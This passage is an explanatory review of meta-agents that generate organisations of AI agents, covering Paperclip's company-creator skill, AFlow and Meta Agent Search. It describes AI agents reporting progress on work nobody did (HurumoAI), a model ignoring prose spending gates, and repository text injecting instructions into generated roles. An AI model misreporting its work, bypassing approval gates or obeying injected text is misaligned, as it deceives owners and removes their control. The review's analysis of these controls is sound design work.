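# Meta-agents that design organisations of AI agents: how they generate companies, roles and workflows, and how the results can be checked

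## What an agent organisation is and what a meta-agent writes

A meta-agent is an AI agent that designs other agents and how they work together. Starting from a description of a goal, it writes instructions for a set of worker agents, gives each of them tools, and decides who acts when and who answers to whom. The result is an agent organisation. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noted in *FlowReasoner* that people still designed most such systems by hand, which is slow to repeat for every new kind of task. The literature on automating this design work is now sizeable. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) counted 39 works that directly optimise the workflows of language-model agents.

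An organisation of this kind is also a set of rules that determine, for example, which agent can read customer records and which can spend money. When a model writes those rules, someone has to check whether they are good before other agents start working under them.

### What an agent is

The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. After collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users, the programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defined an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, some of which may be a request to use a tool, for example to look up an order. A program around the model, part of its scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model then requests another tool or finishes, and the loop always has some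 stopping condition.

*Agents*, a page in the documentation for OpenAI's developer toolkit, similarly defines an agent as a model plus instructions, tools and some optional settings. Only the name and instructions are required. OpenAI's beginner tutorial, *Building agents*, adds guardrails, which describe what the agent should not do. Much of the difference between one agent and another is therefore text, which a language model can write. Willison considered adding "set by a user" after "goal" but decided against it because in some products another model already sets the goal.

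### The parts of an organisation

The owner of a small shop might give a meta-agent a two-sentence specification for a refund desk: "Decide the refund requests that customers send by e-mail, and pay the valid ones within two days. A person must approve every refund above $200." The meta-agent might write three worker agents. An intake agent reads the e-mail and finds the order, a reviewer compares the request with the shop's refund policy and records a decision, and a payer sends the money. Only the payer has the payment tool, only the reviewer can mark a request as approved, and the reviewer must forward anything above $200 to the owner. The meta-agent would have to invent most of this. The specification does not mention a reviewer, and it leaves open whether two refunds of $150 on one order count as $300.

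An agent's role consists of its instructions, tools and responsibilities. Its permissions are what it can actually read, change or spend, and these can easily differ from its role. The payer's instructions may include "never pay without approval", but the model can still make an unapproved payment unless the payment system rejects it.

Communication links determine what one agent learns from another. *From Agents to Edges* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a link that fails even though the sending agent makes no mistake. One agent sees the values 10 and 10 and reports a mean of 10. Another holds the value 100 and needs the mean of all three. If it averages 10 and 100, it gets 55 instead of the correct 40, because it wasn't told how many values the first mean covered. In an experiment with a chain of four agents, Lin and colleagues used a new method to rewrite the instructions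 about what to pass on and how to read it, and left the roles and links unchanged. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the combined score for answers and supporting evidence rose from 30.0 to 61.3. The starting instructions were simple and generic, and a general-purpose prompt optimiser came within two points of the new method, so most of the gain probably comes from having better instructions at all. The result still suggests that an organisation's performance depends heavily on what its agents tell each other, which a diagram of the links doesn't specify.

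The workflow is the order in which agents act, what each passes on, and when the work stops. The control structure determines who may assign, approve, hire, spend, change the rules and stop the work. OpenAI's documentation describes two arrangements of nearly the same agents that differ in who controls the conversation. In one, a customer-facing agent calls a booking agent and a refund agent as tools and stays in charge throughout. In the other, a triage agent hands the customer over to the refund agent, which receives the history and continues the conversation. Neither arrangement by itself determines how much the refund agent may pay out. Willison objects to thinking of agents as staff because an agent, unlike a human employee, cannot take responsibility for a decision. If he is right, a line of authority in an agent organisation has to end at a person.

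The formal definitions are much thinner than this. Gao and colleagues write a multi-agent system as

S = {A, W},

where A = {A₁, …, Aₙ} is the set of agents and W is the workflow of their collaboration. Other definitions open up the agent a little. In *MOC* (2026) each agent has a role and a set of plug-in tools, and links between agents carry information. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025) uses a model, a prompting strategy and tools. None of these has a term for permissions or for authority.

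A list of tools implies some permissions, since an agent without a payment tool cannot pay. But a bare list cannot specify conditions such as "up to $200" or "only after another agent has approved", or who may edit the list. The definition that Yue and colleagues use comes closer to covering permissions. It has five parts: nodes, links, the settings of each node, a scheduling rule, and the set of changes that the system may make to its own structure. The last part limits which changes are possible, but the definition does not cover who may order them. Lin and colleagues keep tool permissions and access to information fixed throughout their search, which is sensible but requires someone else to set them correctly.

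The omission did little harm in Gao and colleagues' work because they tested on programming exercises, where the main consequence of a bad design is a failed test. The omission matters more on the refund desk, because A and W could be the same whether or not the payer can raise its own limit.

### Graphs and state machines

Most generated workflows take one of two forms. A directed graph is a set of points, the nodes, with arrows between them, the edges. It is acyclic if nobody can follow the arrows from a node and come back to it. In a directed acyclic graph of agents, each node is an agent and each arrow carries a message. The refund desk gives a graph with three nodes:

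- intake → reviewer (the request and the order)
- reviewer → payer (the decision)
- intake → payer (the customer's account details)

The agents run in topological order, which means that each agent waits for all the agents whose messages it needs. Here the only such order is intake, reviewer, payer. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) gives the usual reason for choosing this form, which is that information never flows backwards, so the designer needs no special rules for breaking out of a loop. However, a case cannot go back either, so if the payer notices that the order belongs to a different customer, it cannot return the case to intake.

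A finite state machine allows such returns. It consists of a set of possible inputs, a finite set of states, a start state, one or more final states, and a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of state and input. The nodes are now situations in which the work can be, where in the graph they were agents. A version of the refund desk with three states could look like this:

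- *review* (start): if the receipt is missing, go to *ask*; if the decision is ready, go to *close*
- *ask*: when the customer replies, go back to *review*
- *close* (final): pay the refund or send the refusal

*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) introduces a meta-agent that generates state machines. Each state has an agent that does the work, an instruction for that agent, a list of "listeners" that receive its output, and a condition verifier. The verifier is a second model call that decides whether the output meets one of the conditions for moving on. If it meets none, the verifier gives feedback and the agent tries again. Zhang and colleagues point out that a linear chain of agents is a state machine in which every state has a single exit, so their design also covers linear chains.

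A state machine is also harder to check than the three-node graph above, which finishes after three steps. *Review* and *ask* could alternate until a limit stops them. MetaAgent (2025) sets a maximum number of transitions and counts reaching it as failure. In a textbook state machine, the transition function is a table, so a program can list which inputs lead where. In MetaAgent (2025), the conditions are sentences in ordinary language. The verifier that judges them has the same system prompt as the agent whose work it judges, with the conditions added at the end, so the check is not very independent.

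### The design cycle

Descriptions of these systems vary, but the steps are roughly the same. Someone supplies a specification, which states the goal and limits, and the meta-agent proposes a candidate design. Before anything runs, the candidate is checked, for example to confirm that every tool in it exists or that an invariant holds, such as no agent reporting to itself through a chain of managers. The worker agents then run on real or sample tasks, an evaluator scores the result, and the meta-agent revises the design, which is checked and tested again.

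Checking a workflow and running it reveal different faults. Yue and colleagues distinguish the workflow's reusable template, the graph used in a given run, and the trace, which records what happened in that run, including failures, retries and costs. A reader can see from the template that the payer lacks a payment tool, but can see only from a trace that the reviewer approves every request containing a sad story.

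Some systems revise a design without running it. Zhang and colleagues found that their first designs often failed because they had far too many states. They had a model compare the states two at a time and merge those whose agents had roles too similar to justify keeping both, until no more merges were possible. This step needs no test data, though they later confirmed that performance fell when they left it out. Yue and colleagues conclude from the literature on automated search that the search method is often less of a limit than the form in which the designs are written and the evaluator that scores them. If the evaluator is poor, a meta-agent will get better at producing designs that score well but may not work well.

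### When the designer acts

A meta-agent can act at three points. It can act once per kind of task, for example by producing one refund desk that handles every request from then on. It can act once per request, writing a new organisation for each e-mail. Or it can keep acting during the run, adding an agent or moving a link when something goes wrong.

Gao and colleagues distinguish task-level from query-level meta-agents in terms of probability. They treat a task as a distribution over queries. A task-level meta-agent looks for one system that does well across the distribution, while a query-level meta-agent designs a system for each query. They trained FlowReasoner to work at the query level, and they criticise one-size-fits-all systems for spending the same effort on easy and hard queries. Yue and colleagues classify generators by when the final structure is created, so they count a generator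 as dynamic if it writes a new workflow for each input, even if all of its training happened beforehand.

The choice has large consequences for checking. An owner can read the design of one refund desk, but nobody will read four hundred a week, so a designer that acts per request needs either automatic checks or limits that a person sets in advance for all the designs. If the structure changes during the run, it must be checked again after every change, while some cases are half-finished and a request may have been approved under a rule that no longer exists. Yue and colleagues similarly write that fixed templates are easier to inspect and constrain but break when the tools or the incoming work change, while flexible structures adapt but have a greater need for explicit spending limits.

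### Organisation design before language models

Computer scientists were automating this kind of design long before agents ran on language models. Horling, Benyo and Lesser (1999) proposed a diagnosis engine that would detect when an organisation of software agents no longer suited its circumstances and drive a change in its structure. *Automated organization design for multi-agent systems* (Sims, Corkill and Lesser, 2007) describes KB-ORG, the fullest early example of an automated designer, and applies it to a network of radar sensors that track vehicles.

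KB-ORG took a formal specification. It listed the expected conditions (at most ten new vehicles at a time, say), the performance requirements (detect each new vehicle within 3 seconds), a tree of goals, and the location and abilities of every agent. The program first matched roles such as scanner and verifier to the goals, and then matched agents to the roles. Whenever it had to split a role among several agents, it created a new goal, to coordinate them, and filled that with managers and subordinates or with peers who negotiate. It compared candidates by a simple measure of utility:

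u = w₁(1 − bandwidth needed / bandwidth available) + w₂(1 − average load on the agents),

where the developer sets the weights w₁ and w₂ according to whether messages or computation are more expensive.

Sims and colleagues report four designs, each generated in a few seconds. For 36 agents on a square of 90 by 90 feet, with a need to limit messages, KB-ORG produced six managers with six agents each, and had the managers do the verifying too, which saved messages. When the need was to limit computation instead, it moved the verifying to separate agents. When the detection limit was cut from 3 seconds to 2, it added one upper manager to resolve conflicts between the scanning schedules. For 100 agents on a larger square, it chose nine managers under two upper managers. The evidence that these designs were good is mostly that they look reasonable and that the first closely resembles one that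 people had made by hand for a similar problem. The search was greedy, so it was not guaranteed to find the best organisation. An exhaustive search was impractical because Horling had earlier shown that the general problem is NEXP-complete, meaning that its difficulty grows very quickly with size.

KB-ORG expressed requirements in a form that a program could calculate with. For example, a 3-second limit on detection becomes a constraint that the radars scan the area at least once every 3 seconds and that every point is visible to at least three of them. A program can then determine whether a group of agents satisfies the constraint. However, a developer first had to write every role in Java, including its responsibilities, its constraints and a function for how well it served each goal. These roles were specific to one domain, so the radar roles could not be reused for a refund desk.

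Language models removed most of that labour. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a software company whose employees are instances of a language model, each with a name, a profile, a goal and constraints in plain English. Despite its name, MetaGPT is not a meta-agent in the sense above, because Hong and colleagues fixed its five roles by hand: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and QA (quality assurance) engineer. The agents work in that order. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, the architect turns that into a list of files and interfaces, and so on through to the tests. The agents exchange documents in a set format because Hong and colleagues expected free conversation to distort information as it passed from agent to agent.

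The next step was to let a model write the roles as well. Anyone who can describe a job, in any line of business, can now get a role for it in seconds, and the worker agent can handle cases that nobody listed. But a role written in English contains no constraint that a program can solve for. "Check refunds carefully" sets no limit on how often the reviewer may be wrong, and two models may interpret it differently. Hong and colleagues had a similar problem when the agents in their first implementations reviewed each other's code and overlooked errors. They then had the engineer agent write tests, run the code and repair it, with at most three retries, which raised the success rate on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, by 5.4 percentage points. A refund policy cannot be run like code, so somebody has to write test cases before it can be checked this way.

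## Paperclip: generating a company from an interview

Paperclip is a program for running a group of AI agents as if they were a company. Its human owner is "the board", the agent at the top is the CEO, and every other agent has a job title and a manager. Paperclip wakes each agent for short working sessions, called heartbeats, in which the agent reads its tasks, does some work and leaves a comment on what comes next. The agents use language models through adapters that connect Paperclip to outside tools such as Claude Code or Codex.

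An owner can create these agents one at a time in a form, or have a meta-agent write the whole company. The meta-agent is an ordinary coding agent that follows a skill, a file of written instructions for one kind of job. Tessl's *company-creator* is a registry copy of the skill that Paperclip publishes for this purpose. The model writes one candidate company without any search or evaluator, and only the person who answers the interview questions judges it.

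### The interview

The skill works from either a description of the company or an existing repository of code and documents. In both cases the agent has to interview the user before it writes any file, and the instructions forbid it to skip this step. For a new company, it asks about six things:

- what the company is for
- which agents it needs
- whether it is a full company or a single department
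- what special skills the agents should have
- how work moves between them
- whether the user wants some starter projects and tasks

It asks two or three questions at a time. It proposes a hiring plan for the user to correct, and isn't supposed to ask "what agents do you want?", because most users have never designed an agent company. The plan typically has three to five agents, with ten or more only if the work clearly demands it.

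This is a sensible way to interview a beginner, but it gives the model's first guess a lot of weight. A shop owner who sees a plausible list of four agents will probably accept it, and is less likely to notice that a fifth is missing. The six topics also leave out spending limits, access to customer data and actions that the agents must never take, so these come up only if the model or the owner thinks of them. For the refund desk, the model would probably propose a CEO, an intake agent, a reviewer and a payer. The interview would be a good time to settle how the $200 limit applies to several refunds on one order, but none of the topics covers this.

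The interview asks whether to create a full company, which gets a CEO who manages everyone, or a department, which doesn't need one. Paperclip gives the CEO role powers that other roles lack, including the power to hire, so a shop owner who answers "company" when a department would do adds an agent with more authority than the work needs.

On the flow of work, the agent proposes one of four patterns and asks whether it fits:

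- **Pipeline**: each agent hands its result to the next, as in the original three-agent refund desk.
- **Hub-and-spoke**: a manager gives separate jobs to specialists, who report back. The CEO sends the request to the reviewer, gets the decision back, and then instructs the payer.
- **Collaborative**: a few peers work on the same product, as in a design studio.
- **On-demand**: there is no fixed flow, and the user calls on a specialist when one is needed.

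The skill chooses a pipeline for work with a clear sequence and hub-and-spoke for jobs that do not feed into each other. It does not take risk into account, though it probably should. In the pipeline, the reviewer sends its approval directly to the payer, but in the hub-and-spoke version the CEO relays it and could pass on the wrong amount or an approval that the reviewer never gave.

### The files

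After the interview, the agent reads the *Agent Companies Specification*, a draft standard that describes a company as a folder of plain text files. Each file has a few labelled fields at the top and ordinary prose below. People can read the files without special software, and the format is meant to work with other programs besides Paperclip. A shortened package for the refund desk might look like this:

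```
refund-desk/COMPANY.md

  name: Refund Desk
  slug: refund-desk
  schema: agentcompanies/v1
  goals:
    - Decide refund requests and pay valid ones within two days

refund-desk/agents/ceo/AGENTS.md

  name: CEO
  reportsTo: null

  You watch the queue of refund requests and deal with
  anything that the other agents cannot resolve.

refund-desk/agents/payer/AGENTS.md

  name: Payer
  reportsTo: ceo
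  skills:
    - send-refund

You start when the Reviewer assigns you an approved refund.
  Pay it, record the payment and close the task. Never pay
  without the Reviewer's approval. A person must approve
  every refund above $200.

refund-desk/.paperclip.yaml

  agents:
    payer:
      inputs:
        env:
          PAYMENT_KEY:
            kind: secret
            requirement: required
```

COMPANY.md is the entry point and sets the company's name and goals. The prose in each AGENTS.md file becomes that agent's instructions. The names under "skills" point to further instruction files, which may contain scripts. The reportsTo field names the agent's manager and is "null" for the CEO, who has none.

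The reportsTo field records reporting lines, which can differ from the workflow. The payer, for example, reports to the CEO but gets its work from the reviewer. The skill requires the prose of every role to state where work comes from, what the agent produces, who receives it, and what event starts the agent. It also adds standard working rules: start at once, leave a record of progress, name the person or agent who can unblock a stuck task, and respect budgets and approval gates. The pattern the user chose in the interview therefore exists only as sentences spread over several files. A program can draw the reporting lines from the package, but it cannot list the handoffs without interpreting English, so nobody can mechanically check that every refund goes through the reviewer before it reaches the payer.

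In April 2026, Paperclip (2026) introduced execution policies, which could close this gap. A policy attaches review and approval stages to a task, and the software sends the task through each stage in turn. The company-creator skill does not mention these policies.

The last file holds settings for Paperclip itself. In this example, it declares that the payer needs a payment key, whose value stays outside the package. The skill lets the agent request a credential only for a role that needs it, which is close to least privilege. The specification also puts permissions, budgets and approval policies in this file, and it advises other programs to ignore vendor files they don't understand. A company moved to different software could therefore lose all of these limits while keeping all its roles.

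### The reporting tree

According to Paperclip's *Building Your Org Structure*, every agent except the CEO has exactly one manager, no agent can be its own manager through a chain of others, and the CEO answers to the board. Paperclip's technical reference on agents adds that an agent's manager must belong to the same company. The server rejects a change that breaks the same-company rule or creates a cycle of managers.

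These checks do not quite guarantee a single tree. If each agent has at most one manager and there are no cycles, then anyone who follows the managers upwards from any agent must arrive at an agent without a manager. There could be several such agents, each at the top of its own tree. A single tree requires a further condition:

number of active agents with reportsTo: null = 1.

Older Paperclip documentation lists the single root among the invariants that the software enforces. According to the current guide, however, a second root can appear when an agent loses its manager, for example when the board terminates that manager. The owner then has to repair the chart by hand. Until then, the agent has no manager to report a blocked task to.

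The older documentation also lists a rule that the budgets of an agent's direct reports must not add up to more than the agent's own budget. Its worked example breaks this rule. The CEO has $1,000 a month, but the technology and marketing chiefs, who report to the CEO, have $2,000 and $1,500. A program would catch this error immediately, which is a good reason to write invariants as code rather than as documentation.

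A company can satisfy all of these rules and still be badly designed. The reporting tree doesn't show who approves what, so a refund desk where the agent that pays refunds also approves them would pass, despite having no separation of duties.

### When the CEO wants to hire

A generated company doesn't stay as its author left it. If the refund desk receives more e-mail than one reviewer can handle, the CEO can decide that it needs a second. An agent that hires follows another skill from Paperclip (2026), which requires either board access or a specific permission to create agents. The CEO role has this permission by default, and other roles start without it. The CEO sends the server a proposal with the new agent's name, role, abilities, manager, adapter and monthly budget, and may attach the task that prompted the hire. (OneManCompany, a research system, also automates reviews and dismissals.)

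According to Paperclip's *Handle board approvals for hires*, a setting determines whether the board must approve new agents. With approval switched on, the server creates the agent in a pending state, with no heartbeats, keys or skills, and the board approves the proposal, rejects it or sends it back for revision. Approval activates the agent and wakes the CEO to continue. Rejection terminates the draft agent and deletes nothing else. With approval switched off, the agent becomes active immediately and the board gets no request.

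The setting has been off by default for new companies since the release of 28 April 2026, which left existing companies as they were (Paperclip, 2026). An owner could easily miss this change because the user guide, Paperclip's *Approvals*, still states that an agent that wants a subordinate "can't just create the agent itself", which is true only with the setting on. An imported company brings its own value for the setting, so whoever wrote the package may have decided whether its agents can hire without asking. Paperclip advises owners to check this after an import.

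A CEO agent cannot switch the setting off. According to Paperclip's *Companies*, the board can change the full company record, but the CEO can change only the name, description, colour and logo. This is right, because an approval rule has little value if the agent it restrains can remove it. The CEO can still extend its reach in other ways, such as by giving other agents permission to hire. That permission also covers changes to other agents' configuration, so an owner cannot use it alone to let an agent recruit but not reconfigure others.

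A company's CEO can also import a package into it, but the import can only affect that company and cannot overwrite what is already there. The import documentation does not specify whether agents in a package need board approval, as ordinary hires do. An owner who relies on hire approval should first import a harmless package to check whether approval is required.

### How a budget stops an agent

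Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run* describes spending caps that can apply to a company, an agent or a project. At 80% of the cap, the software records a warning and work continues. At 100%, it pauses whatever the cap covers, cancels runs that are waiting or in progress, and refuses new ones, but tasks stay assigned. Only a person on the board can raise the cap, though monthly caps reset on the first of the month.

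The software counts the cost of a run when the run finishes, so spending can exceed the cap. In Paperclip's example, a research agent with a cap of $50 has spent $47 when a run that costs $6 ends, and the pause takes effect at $53. In general, if B is the cap and c₁, …, cₖ are the costs of the runs that the software has not yet counted, then recorded spending was still below B when they were under way, and

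final spending < B + c₁ + … + cₖ.

A company with a $500 cap and ten agents, each in the middle of a $6 run, could spend at most just under $560. This is tolerable if single runs are cheap, and Paperclip recommends choosing caps that allow for one last run.

Two other limitations matter more. Agents that run on a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, rather than a pay-per-use key, record a cost of $0, so the cap never stops them. The recorded cost also covers only running the model, so the cap doesn't limit how much money an agent can pay out. If the payer has a budget of $50 a month and sends a customer $5,000 by mistake, only the cost of the run, perhaps a few cents, counts towards the budget.

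### Rules in software and rules in prose

For purchases, Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* recommends a different control. The owner adds a clause to the agent's instructions, for example that it must stop and ask the board before any single expense of $25 or more and before any new subscription. Before such a purchase, the agent files a request, marks its task as blocked, and waits. If the board approves, Paperclip wakes the agent to make the purchase.

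No software enforces this. Paperclip has no way to recognise that a piece of code is about to spend money. To intercept every payment, it would have to monitor every web request, command and file with credentials that an agent might use, which it cannot do because the agents run in outside tools. Paperclip's *Hire Your First Agent* notes that an agent on Claude Code can run terminal commands and has full access to the files in its working directory. Relying on instructions at least leaves a record in the transcript, and owners can easily edit the instructions. But Paperclip concedes that a model that ignores its instructions can bypass the gate, as can an agent imported without the clause. It suggests the budget cap as a safety net, which will catch an agent that uses too much of its model budget but is poor protection against a wrong payment.

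The following table sorts the main rules of the refund desk by what holds them in place.

| Rule | What holds it in place | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is their own manager through a chain | Server check | A second root can still appear |
| Agents act only inside their own company | Server check | Does not restrict the outside tools that run the agents |
| A new hire waits for the board | Server check, if the setting is on | Off by default for new companies |
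| Only the board can raise a budget | Server check | Counts model costs only |
| The payer acts only after the reviewer | The payer's instructions | The model can ignore or misread them |
| A person approves refunds above $200 | The payer's instructions | The same, unless the payment service also enforces it |

The rules at the top concern how the company is organised, while those at the bottom are the ones the shop owner asked for. This is because Paperclip's server controls its own records of agents, tasks and budgets, but the refund happens elsewhere. The owner would do best to set the $200 limit in the payment service, or to withhold the payment key from the agents and have a person release the larger refunds.

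In August 2026, Paperclip (2026) added a feature called Decisions. An agent proposes one exact change, a person approves or declines it, and if it is approved, Paperclip itself applies only that change. Under the older request, the board approves a description and has to trust the agent to do what it described. A Decision removes the need for that trust for changes that Paperclip can carry out, but it still depends on the agent to bring the matter to a person.

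The rules Paperclip enforces can also change while a company stays the same. The April release stopped agents from altering their peers' tasks. The August release let agents with the default trust level leave notes on other agents' tasks, provided that both the agent and the person responsible for its run had access to the task. Paperclip described the wider access as deliberate and told owners to review their settings before upgrading. An owner who checked the refund desk in July would have had to check it again in September, even though its files had not changed.

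### Companies made from somebody else's repository

When the skill starts from a repository, the agent reads the repository's documentation, existing skills and agent settings, and infers the company from them. If the repository contains skills for planning, review, release and testing that depend on each other in that order, the agent infers a pipeline. It then asks the user to confirm its analysis.

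This saves work, but strangers have written part of what the meta-agent reads. A language model does not reliably distinguish material to analyse from instructions to follow. A repository can contain a sentence addressed to the model, perhaps where a human is unlikely to look, and the model may write that instruction into a role or grant an agent a credential it does not need. Once the instruction is in an AGENTS.md file, the worker agent has no reason to treat it differently from the rest of its job. The user's confirmation offers limited protection, because the user confirms a list of agents and a workflow and may never read the full text of each role.

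Skills from outside bring a similar problem. By default, the generated package links to a specific commit of an external skill instead of copying the skill. Under the specification, an importer has to stop if the content does not match its recorded fingerprint, and it must alert the user to scripts. These rules prevent someone from swapping the text later, but they don't make the text safe. The skill used to generate the package directs the agent to record the newest commit in the repository, so the link may well freeze a version that no one has read.

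Paperclip's *Company Commands* describes an import preview that lists what the package would create or change, with any warnings, before the software writes anything. A user can run the preview without importing, or skip the confirmation with a single option. Paperclip states in the notes to an earlier release that imported companies start with their heartbeat timers off, so their agents do not begin scheduled work until somebody turns the timers on. A good time to test the package, for instance for credentials in the wrong role, is before that happens.

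### Whether such companies work

Most of this evidence concerns what the software permits. The skill and the guides offer little evidence on whether the generated companies do good work. They report no comparison between a generated company and an alternative, such as a single agent with the same budget. Tessl gives the text of the skill 86% for quality and lists only low-risk security findings, but the score measures how well the instructions are written. A fair test would give the skill the same specification several times, run the resulting companies on the same cases, and record their errors and costs.

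Two well-known experiments with companies of AI agents illustrate what could go wrong. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, and in the second phase added an AI chief executive to supervise it. The executive was supposed to impose financial discipline, but it granted far more of the shopkeeper's requests for leniency towards customers than it refused, and Anthropic doubted that it had helped the business. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI executives and employees, and found that they reported progress on work that nobody had done.

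People designed both organisations, so neither tests a meta-agent. They are still relevant to Paperclip because its default company also puts a language model in charge of others and has it pass reports up to the board. Giving an agent the title of CEO does not make it a strict supervisor, and an owner who reads only its summaries may read about refunds that the payer never sent.

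## Meta Agent Search and AFlow: searching for a design by trial and score

The Paperclip skill writes one company, and nobody compares it with an alternative. In two research systems from 2024, Meta Agent Search and AFlow, a language model wrote dozens of candidate designs, the system ran each one on questions with known answers, and the scores guided the next attempt. The models behind both systems are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. However, the loop of proposing designs, scoring them and keeping the best is still common and still has the same problems.

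### Meta Agent Search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides automated design into a search space (all the designs the system can express), a search algorithm and an evaluator. Its search space is Python code. Each candidate is a function that takes a question and returns an answer. The function can call a language model any number of times, in different roles, and combine the replies with loops and conditions. In principle, this covers any workflow a computer can run. Hu and colleagues wrote fewer than 100 lines of supporting code, for jobs such as sending a prompt to the model, so the meta-agent only had to write the function.

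Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, keeps an archive of every design so far, together with its score:

```
archive = known hand-made designs, with their scores
repeat 30 times:
    the meta-agent reads the archive and writes an idea, then code
    the meta-agent reviews and revises its code, twice
    run the code on the validation questions
        if it crashes, the meta-agent repairs it (at most 5 times)
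    add the design and its score to the archive
return the archive
```

The meta-agent is prompted to produce designs that are new and interesting as well as good, because a weak but original idea may become useful later. This seems to have happened on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Varied feedback on draft answers appeared in round 5, specialist reviewers in round 11 and simulated human feedback in round 12. The best design combined all three. It calls the model five times, each time to write a program that should solve the puzzle. A "human-like" critic and three experts (on efficiency, readability and simplicity) comment on the drafts, the model revises each draft three times, and a last step decides among the best three. The design is a small organisation with roles and a workflow, but without permissions or lines of authority.

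Hu and colleagues ran a separate search on each of four other benchmarks. GPT-4o was the meta-agent, and the agents it designed used the cheaper GPT-3.5. Each search usually used 128 validation questions, and the final test used 800 others. The table gives the test scores in percent, including those of a second version of the search that started with an empty archive.

| Benchmark | Best hand-made design | Meta Agent Search | Empty archive at the start |
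|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains on reading and maths are large. On MMLU and GPQA, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gains there could be mostly due to chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, in which case no redesign would help much. The designs from the maths search also did well on other maths tests. One scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-made design.

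In the last column, the search surprisingly did 14 points better on maths when it started without good examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that the examples narrowed the range of ideas. The difference may also have been luck, since the margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between searches.

Running code that a model has just written is risky. Hu and colleagues thought that the models they used were very unlikely to write malicious code, but that faulty code could still do damage. They ran everything in isolated containers, inspected the code by hand for harmful behaviour, and put warnings in the software they released. These precautions are sensible for an experiment but would protect a working refund desk less well, because the desk needs a real payment key and a container does not stop it from misusing that key.

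Hu and colleagues also argue that designs written as code are easier to audit. They are partly right, because the code shows exactly which output goes where, unlike the prose roles in a Paperclip package. But someone still has to read it carefully. The winning ARC design contains a line, labelled as a way to avoid redundancy, that splits all the reviewers' feedback into single words, removes the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. The model that revises the draft receives a jumble of words. The design won anyway, perhaps because the jumble still contained useful keywords or because revision helped without any feedback. Nobody can tell from the score which explanation is right, or that the code needs checking at all.

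### AFlow

Two months later, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more efficient search in *AFlow*. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of MetaAgent.) They objected that a growing list of past designs guides the search poorly, because details get lost as the prompt gets longer. AFlow arranges its attempts as a tree. The root is a nearly blank workflow, and every other point in the tree is a complete workflow that differs from its parent by one change.

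AFlow also searches a smaller space. It fixes the model, the output format and the setting for randomness, and varies only the prompts and the code that connects the steps. The meta-agent can use ready-made building blocks called operators, such as one that picks the best of several answers and one that reviews and revises a draft. The operators saved effort but weren't essential, since the search reached 93.1% on GSM8K without them and 93.5% with them.

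AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that mostly tries promising branches but still explores others. It runs for at most 20 rounds, each with four steps.

The round starts with selection. AFlow takes the three best workflows so far plus the blank one, and picks one of them at random with probability

P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

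where n is the number of workflows to choose from, sᵢ is the score of workflow i and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every workflow an equal chance. The second favours high scores, more strongly as α grows, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the scores are 80, 78 and 75, with 70 for the blank workflow. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4, the chances are 55%, 27%, 12% and 6%. Zhang and colleagues give these values in their main text but swap them in their detailed algorithm, and the swap changes the chances to 38%, 29%, 20% and 14%. The scale matters even more. If the scores are fractions such as 0.80 instead of percentages, the four chances are almost equal and the search hardly favours good workflows at all.

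In the next step, expansion, the meta-agent makes a single change to the selected workflow. It sees the earlier changes to that workflow, whether each one helped, and logs of wrong answers. AFlow then evaluates the new workflow by running it five times on the validation questions and averaging the scores.

Finally, AFlow records the change under the parent workflow as a success or a failure, and adds the score to the list it will select from next time. In one search on GSM8K, for example, the meta-agent added a reviewer that altered answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. If AFlow returns to the same parent, the meta-agent will have a record that this change failed. A textbook tree search would instead pass the score up to the root and choose its path down from there.

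When run with GPT-4o-mini, AFlow's designs averaged 80.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 76.0% for the best hand-made method and 67.2% for Meta Agent Search. The Meta Agent Search score needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues ran that method themselves, and it scored below a single plain call to the model, which averaged 72.8%. Either the search went badly or it chose a design that had been lucky on the validation questions. AFlow's largest gain over the hand-made methods, about 10 points, was on the MBPP programming exercises, where one of its operators can run a draft program against the first test case of each exercise. The hand-made methods have no such step, so part of the gain probably comes from seeing a test.

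AFlow's workflows were cheap to run. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, one workflow running on the cheaper DeepSeek-V2.5 matched a plain call to GPT-4o at 93.9%, and the test cost 3 cents instead of 64. These figures exclude the cost of the search. An outside team paid about $44 for one AFlow search with the recommended settings (*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, 2025). At a saving of 61 cents per run, recovering that cost would take about 72 runs of the full HumanEval test. A search by Hu and colleagues cost $300 to $500.

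All six benchmarks have answer keys. For work without one, Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the evaluator and compared its scores with those of three people. In a search for a workflow that writes novels, GPT-4o and the people gave their highest scores to the same round out of eight, but GPT-4o scored bad work much higher. It gave the first round 12 points out of 20, while the people gave it 2. Such scores may be good enough to rank designs, but not to decide whether one is fit for use. AFlow also rewarded only accuracy, so nothing in the search would have stopped a workflow from becoming less safe.

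### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a search produces thirty candidates that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%. The evaluator tests each on 100 questions. The standard error of one score, which is the typical size of its random error, is

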